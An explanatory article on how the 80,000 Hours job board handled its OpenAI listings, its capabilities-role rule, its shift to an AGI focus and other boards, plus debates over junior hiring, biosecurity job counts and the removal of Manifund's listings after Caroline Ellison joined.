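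The phrase "HR practices" linked to a *Washington Post* article about clauses that discouraged OpenAI staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the update but thought Barnes had picked the wrong article. He said he would warn a friend thinking of joining OpenAI that the company had threatened to take back stock people had already earned, worth millions of dollars, unless they agreed not to criticize it. He recommended the journalist Kelsey Piper's reporting on this, but noted that OpenAI seemed to have released most people from the agreements. When Arnold objected that both practices were bad, Nanda said he would include both if there was room.

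Nanda's test suits a job board because readers are about to make a decision that affects their income. "HR practices" could mean anything from slow payroll to bullying, so applicants who did not follow the link would not learn that the company had threatened people's pay to keep them quiet. The August text also didn't mention that safety staff had left because they felt unable to do their work, which was what Arnold most wanted applicants to know.

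Ellen still had other objections. In July he noted that the board had restricted its OpenAI listings only after the superalignment team was gone, and three years after an earlier group of safety researchers had left. He also noted that it still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic. He thought Barnes had understated how much the policy had changed. Barnes had described the removed OpenAI jobs as "more tangentially safety-related", but only five months earlier Hilton had defended jobs unrelated to safety.

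### The rule on capabilities work

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in the 2024 debate that effective altruists should treat work at AI companies as shameful and stop advertising it. He raised the subject again after 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy towards AI in 2025. Barnes asked him which jobs he meant, since "our policy is to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies". That policy excludes jobs that involve making AI systems more powerful, including some that Hilton's career capital argument had allowed. Barnes added that his team could make mistakes and wanted to hear about any job that was a safety role in name only.

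He also ruled out listing a job he thought did net harm in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else, calling this "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". Nor would he list a job that someone would have to do badly in order to do good. Under these rules, JackM's argument that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway could rarely justify a listing. In principle, Barnes allowed one exception, for a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a typical user of the board would make it better, though he could not think of an example.

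Miller replied that these judgements assume people can eventually control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and he saw no good reason to think they can. If they cannot, he argued, all safety research at companies trying to build such an AI is safetywashing, because it creates a false sense of security and encourages the companies to continue. This would undermine much of Barnes's case for alignment jobs but less of his case for security jobs, since a stolen model is dangerous whether or not anyone could have aligned it. A team that measures catastrophic risks might also produce evidence that persuades a government to stop the work.

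By June 2026 the board's published policy was clearer about endorsement than Barnes had been in 2024. 80,000 Hours said that a listing meant "we endorse the role, not the organisation" and implied nothing about the employer's mission or other vacancies. It advised that taking a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good" almost never makes sense. A less harmful job at a harmful organization could be worth taking, but it had to be significantly better than the alternatives, because working there may corrupt a person's values or signal support for what the organization does. The FAQ did not include the rule against capabilities jobs, which Barnes had stated only in his reply to Miller. Reviewing a listing normally took less than a minute, so the board still depended heavily on the team's earlier judgement of the employer, and the FAQ did not explain how such a short review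 could catch a mislabelled safety job at a familiar company.

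## The job board after 80,000 Hours put AI first, 2025 to 2026

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its new effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) considered it plausible that frontier AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. The organization had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, but its programmes had given it varying amounts of attention. Bowerman wanted the organization to concentrate on AI before laws and norms for AGI were in place.

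80,000 Hours kept its older articles and podcasts online but planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, which left room for an article on pandemics, since AI could make them more dangerous. Bowerman expected the job board to change less than the articles. Writing about malaria takes time away from writing about AI, but adding a malaria job to the board takes little time away from finding AI jobs.

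In the discussion below the announcement, Barnes said the board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, but with a higher bar, mostly for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He interpreted the new focus broadly enough to include biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons), nuclear security and even building effective altruism, all of which he thought mattered if AGI was close. He also planned to display some jobs more prominently, because he believed the best could do far more good than the rest, and conversations with experts had given him some idea of which they were.

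Barnes told Manuel Allgaier, a forum user, that the higher bar would mainly change how much effort his team spent looking for jobs, rather than how strictly it judged each one. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found them, already identify promising employers in global health and animal welfare, and Barnes remained keen to list jobs at those employers. Much of the time his team had spent finding new jobs and judging borderline ones would go to AI safety. Jobs at well-known charities would therefore be little affected, but the team might never notice a job at an obscure one. That is a larger loss than Bowerman's comparison with articles suggests, because applicants can find the well-known charities without a job board.

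Barnes was "very glad" that 80,000 Hours was putting AI first, but not that the world had come to need it. He offered sympathy to friends and organizations who felt left behind, and agreed with a friend who had said, "I hate that this is the timeline we're in." Nick Laing, another forum user, thought the announcement would have been far better if it had opened with this sentiment, though he recognised that this would only have softened the news.

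### Objections and other job boards

The main practical objection was that 80,000 Hours was giving up something nobody else could quickly replace. Rocky, a forum user who found the new direction valuable, wanted the organisation to keep a broad service under the old name and launch the AI work separately. Smaller projects lacked its thirteen years of refinement, its search rankings and its readers' trust. Rocky also argued that if AGI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, even if they doubted the forecasts about AI. Håkon Harnes also asked about a separate brand, and about the effect on people who first reach effective altruism through global health or animal welfare. In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, a young newcomer accepted that the change might be justified but was wary because of the lack of transparency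 and outside input.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to Rocky that the organization had considered a separate AI site and might still create one. The immediate question, they said, was what to do with the existing staff and website, and the website did not convey how urgent the organization believed AI was. That is a good reason to change the website, since an organization that expects AGI within a few years would mislead readers by presenting AI as one problem among many, but the change does not address the gap Rocky described. Barnes read the strategy broadly, which met part of the objection because nuclear and biosecurity specialists could still find jobs on the board, but someone committed to global health had to look elsewhere more often.

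Allgaier had raised the idea of a board that treated all causes alike. Barnes thought it possible but perhaps not the best use of anyone's effort, because three boards already covered different causes. His own covered existential risk, that of Probably Good, another career advice organization, leaned towards global health, and that of Animal Advocacy Careers specialised in animal welfare. Allgaier answered that this division would work only if enough job seekers knew about the other two boards. He suggested linking to them from the 80,000 Hours board, or copying the vacancies from all three into a single board with a prominent place on a busy site such as effectivealtruism.org.

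By June 2026 the 80,000 Hours FAQ linked to both boards and several others. One was Climatebase, which listed jobs at climate technology companies and nonprofits. This was useful because none of Barnes's three boards specialised in climate. Another was the EA Opportunities Board, which listed internships, volunteering and other openings. According to *Moving on from the EA Forum*, by the former head of the team responsible for it, this board moved to effectivealtruism.org in 2025, regularly drew more views than any other page there, and added full-time jobs in 2026. That was close to what Allgaier had wanted. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the boards place people.

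When a forum user called Jian asked how to choose among the boards, Barnes recommended his own to people who expected transformative AI in the coming years. It selected jobs with that prospect in mind, including jobs for building career capital. He said anyone less sure about the timing would find more variety on the other boards. He apologised for sending people to several sites but was glad that boards with different philosophies existed.

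### Why strong applicants fail

Well-qualified people often apply for many jobs in effective altruism and AI safety without success, while employers there say they cannot find the people they need. Barnes gave two explanations to Nicolae, a forum user who had asked about this. He said applicants with great credentials often lack a particular skill or the "high context" a job requires, meaning close familiarity with effective altruism or AI safety. He also said an organization working on a neglected problem may not have enough managers to take on more people. Nicolae had wondered whether employers kept teams small to avoid extra meetings and reviews, but Barnes thought this understated how hard it is to coordinate a growing team. He referred Nicolae to his recent blog post for more on both points.

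Nicolae saw nothing special in the first explanation. An employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who can deliver soonest with the least supervision and pass over someone who would be excellent after a couple of months of training. On this account, a rejected applicant may be able to do the job. Barnes could still be right that the successful candidate knew the field better. Telling a shortage from ordinary competition would require knowing how often employers leave a job unfilled after seeing all the applicants, and how much worse they expect the runner-up to be. Neither man gave these figures.

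Readers responded more sharply to the second explanation. One imagined a vegan restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out of jackfruit after the first 50 customers. Another granted that Barnes might be largely right but saw a mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having jobs for fewer than half of the good people who want to. They also asked whether a field needs more people if its organizations cannot absorb them. If management is the bottleneck, the accurate appeal is for experienced managers and founders, and a general call for more people will leave more of them waiting for jobs.

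Barnes gave a partial answer in other discussions, urging people not to treat jobs at effective altruist organizations as the only way to do good. He wrote that almost all impactful jobs are elsewhere, and that the world's problems need more talented people even if the movement does not. He suggested looking for government jobs that influence policy, learning at a start-up, or finding a co-founder and filling a gap themselves. He also called earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, the best option for many people. Siobhan Ball, a forum user, pointed out that for people the movement had encouraged to plan their careers around it, his board was still the obvious place to look. Barnes's advice gives these people more options, but they may have spent years preparing for a narrower set of jobs.

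### Jobs that nobody advertises

Some jobs never appear on a job board. A forum user estimated that 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the movement go to people outside the usual open hiring rounds, and that relying on advertisements therefore cuts a person's chances roughly in half. Barnes said he had the same impression, but that the share depended heavily on seniority. He guessed that employers make over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior ones without a public posting.

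His guess is compatible with the user's range. Suppose a fraction *s* of all hires are senior, the rest are junior, and the two rates are exactly 80% and 20%. Then

share of hires without a posting = 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*.

This comes to 30% if one hire in six is senior and 50% if half of them are. But the average is a poor guide for any particular person, because on Barnes's figures junior applicants who read only advertisements miss one job in five and senior applicants miss at least four in five. The 80,000 Hours board lists publicly advertised vacancies, so better searching by Barnes's team would do little to help senior applicants.

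People disagree about whether such hiring is fair. Laura González Salmerón, who manages advising at 80,000 Hours, had called it pure luck when an employer asks someone who happens to remember you. Ball thought this undervalued merit, because nobody gets a good reputation in a small community by accident. But an equally capable person who lives far from that community and has never met anyone in it won't have that reputation.

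### Counting biosecurity jobs

After looking for work in biosecurity, a forum user called rjain wrote that the field often selects people who already have a lot of experience. Barnes checked this against the job board's records and replied with the number of biosecurity jobs his team had posted in 2025 under each experience tag.

| Experience tag | Jobs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 | 11% |
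| Entry-level and junior (1–4 years) | 12 | 4% |
| Junior | 69 | 24% |
| Junior and mid (5–9 years) | 31 | 11% |
| Mid | 73 | 25% |
| Mid and senior (10+ years) | 20 | 7% |
| Senior | 40 | 14% |
| Multiple levels | 10 | 3% |

Of the 287 jobs, 113 (39%) had only an entry-level tag, a junior tag or both. Including jobs open to both junior and mid-level applicants raises the share to half. Only 14% were for senior people alone. Barnes agreed that young people had few openings, but he did not think this was because employers preferred experience. He cautioned that his team misses some jobs and that its own values shape what it posts.

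In reply, rjain wrote that many of the early-career openings were part-time projects, chances to test one's fit, or expression-of-interest forms, and that the full-time jobs tagged as junior were often open to senior people too or required a master's degree or a PhD. rjain thought it would be hard to find more than five to ten jobs on a given day that a young person without a PhD could compete for. Another reader suggested checking whom employers hired, since fierce competition could mean that junior jobs went to experienced people.

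Part of the disagreement comes from comparing Barnes's running total with rjain's figure for a single day. If 113 jobs appeared evenly over twelve months and each stayed open for one month, about nine would be open at any time. That is within rjain's range even before excluding jobs that require a doctorate. Barnes's counts show that employers advertise many junior biosecurity jobs, but they don't measure how many beginners get one, which was closer to rjain's concern.

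### Labels and matching

When Yonatan Cale raised the confusion over jobs listed for career capital, Barnes disputed that the category was a "hidden feature". He pointed to the "Career development" tag and to the explanation in the commonly used "Areas" menu and in the FAQ.

The tag covers fewer jobs than Cale might want. 80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that it also expects career capital to be a primary benefit of entry-level and junior jobs that deal directly with a pressing problem. Such a job can appear under AI safety or biosecurity even though its main value lies in what the employee does years later. By 2026 visitors to the 80,000 Hours job board could exclude career development from their results, but some of the remaining jobs would still lack a large immediate effect.

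Visitors could also choose to see only highlighted jobs, which put Barnes's 2025 plan for the strongest vacancies into practice. The board offered to match vacancies to a visitor's background and had a "Personalised Chat". Barnes had told Jian that he planned new features for the end of the year and that colleagues were working hard to make the advisor bot useful to job seekers. According to the 80,000 Hours staff page, product engineer Luca De Leo builds the AI career advisor and related products. Good matching could help people avoid applying for jobs that need context they lack, though it cannot create more jobs or managers.

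### The removal of Manifund's listings

Barnes also removed job listings from the board that came from Manifund, a charity that helps donors fund projects in AI safety and other effective altruist causes. He later wrote in a forum comment that he had decided to do so when he read the news, and had not announced it. He did not give a date or identify the news or the jobs.

The news was most likely an announcement on 11 September 2026. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed that "Carol", who had worked at the charity since July, was Caroline Ellison. She had run Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the crypto exchange FTX, and gone to prison for her part in the fraud there. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, argued that she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence. He also valued her work, including a tool that found wrongly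 recorded transactions, and he apologised for the use of a pseudonym at a charity that prides itself on openness.

Cate Hall, one of the first to comment, said the hire showed terrible judgement and would damage other effective altruist organizations. Another reader asked whether Chen had advertised the job on 80,000 Hours or the EA Opportunities Board so that he could compare candidates. Chen said Ellison had asked about joining when she came to his booth at a festival.

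The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, soon said it would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). Austin Chen called the response "entirely reasonable".

Manifund was already in a legal dispute with the FTX estate. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that the estate was demanding at least $1,508,000 from Chen's organizations, which had received a $500,000 grant from the FTX Future Fund in 2022. Chen said that Manifund had passed most of the grant on to charities and had offered to return the rest. Barnes's comment does not show whether the lawsuit affected his decision.

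He was replying to a comment that he took to imply that a silent majority in effective altruism still considered Manifund usable. He suspected that most organizations, like the job board, opposed working with Manifund again but had not said so. His own decision was one piece of evidence for this, but the silence of other organizations is consistent with either view.

The removal seems to conflict with the board's stated policy of endorsing jobs, not employers, under which Barnes had kept some OpenAI listings after losing confidence in that company. Manifund's small size could explain the difference. Chen said that the people behind Manifund were "just me" before Ellison came, so anyone who joined would have depended heavily on his judgement. Barnes gave no reason for the removal. 80,000 Hours tells readers to treat a job's absence from the board as neutral, so a job seeker who noticed that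 Manifund's listings were gone would have had no reason to take it as a warning.
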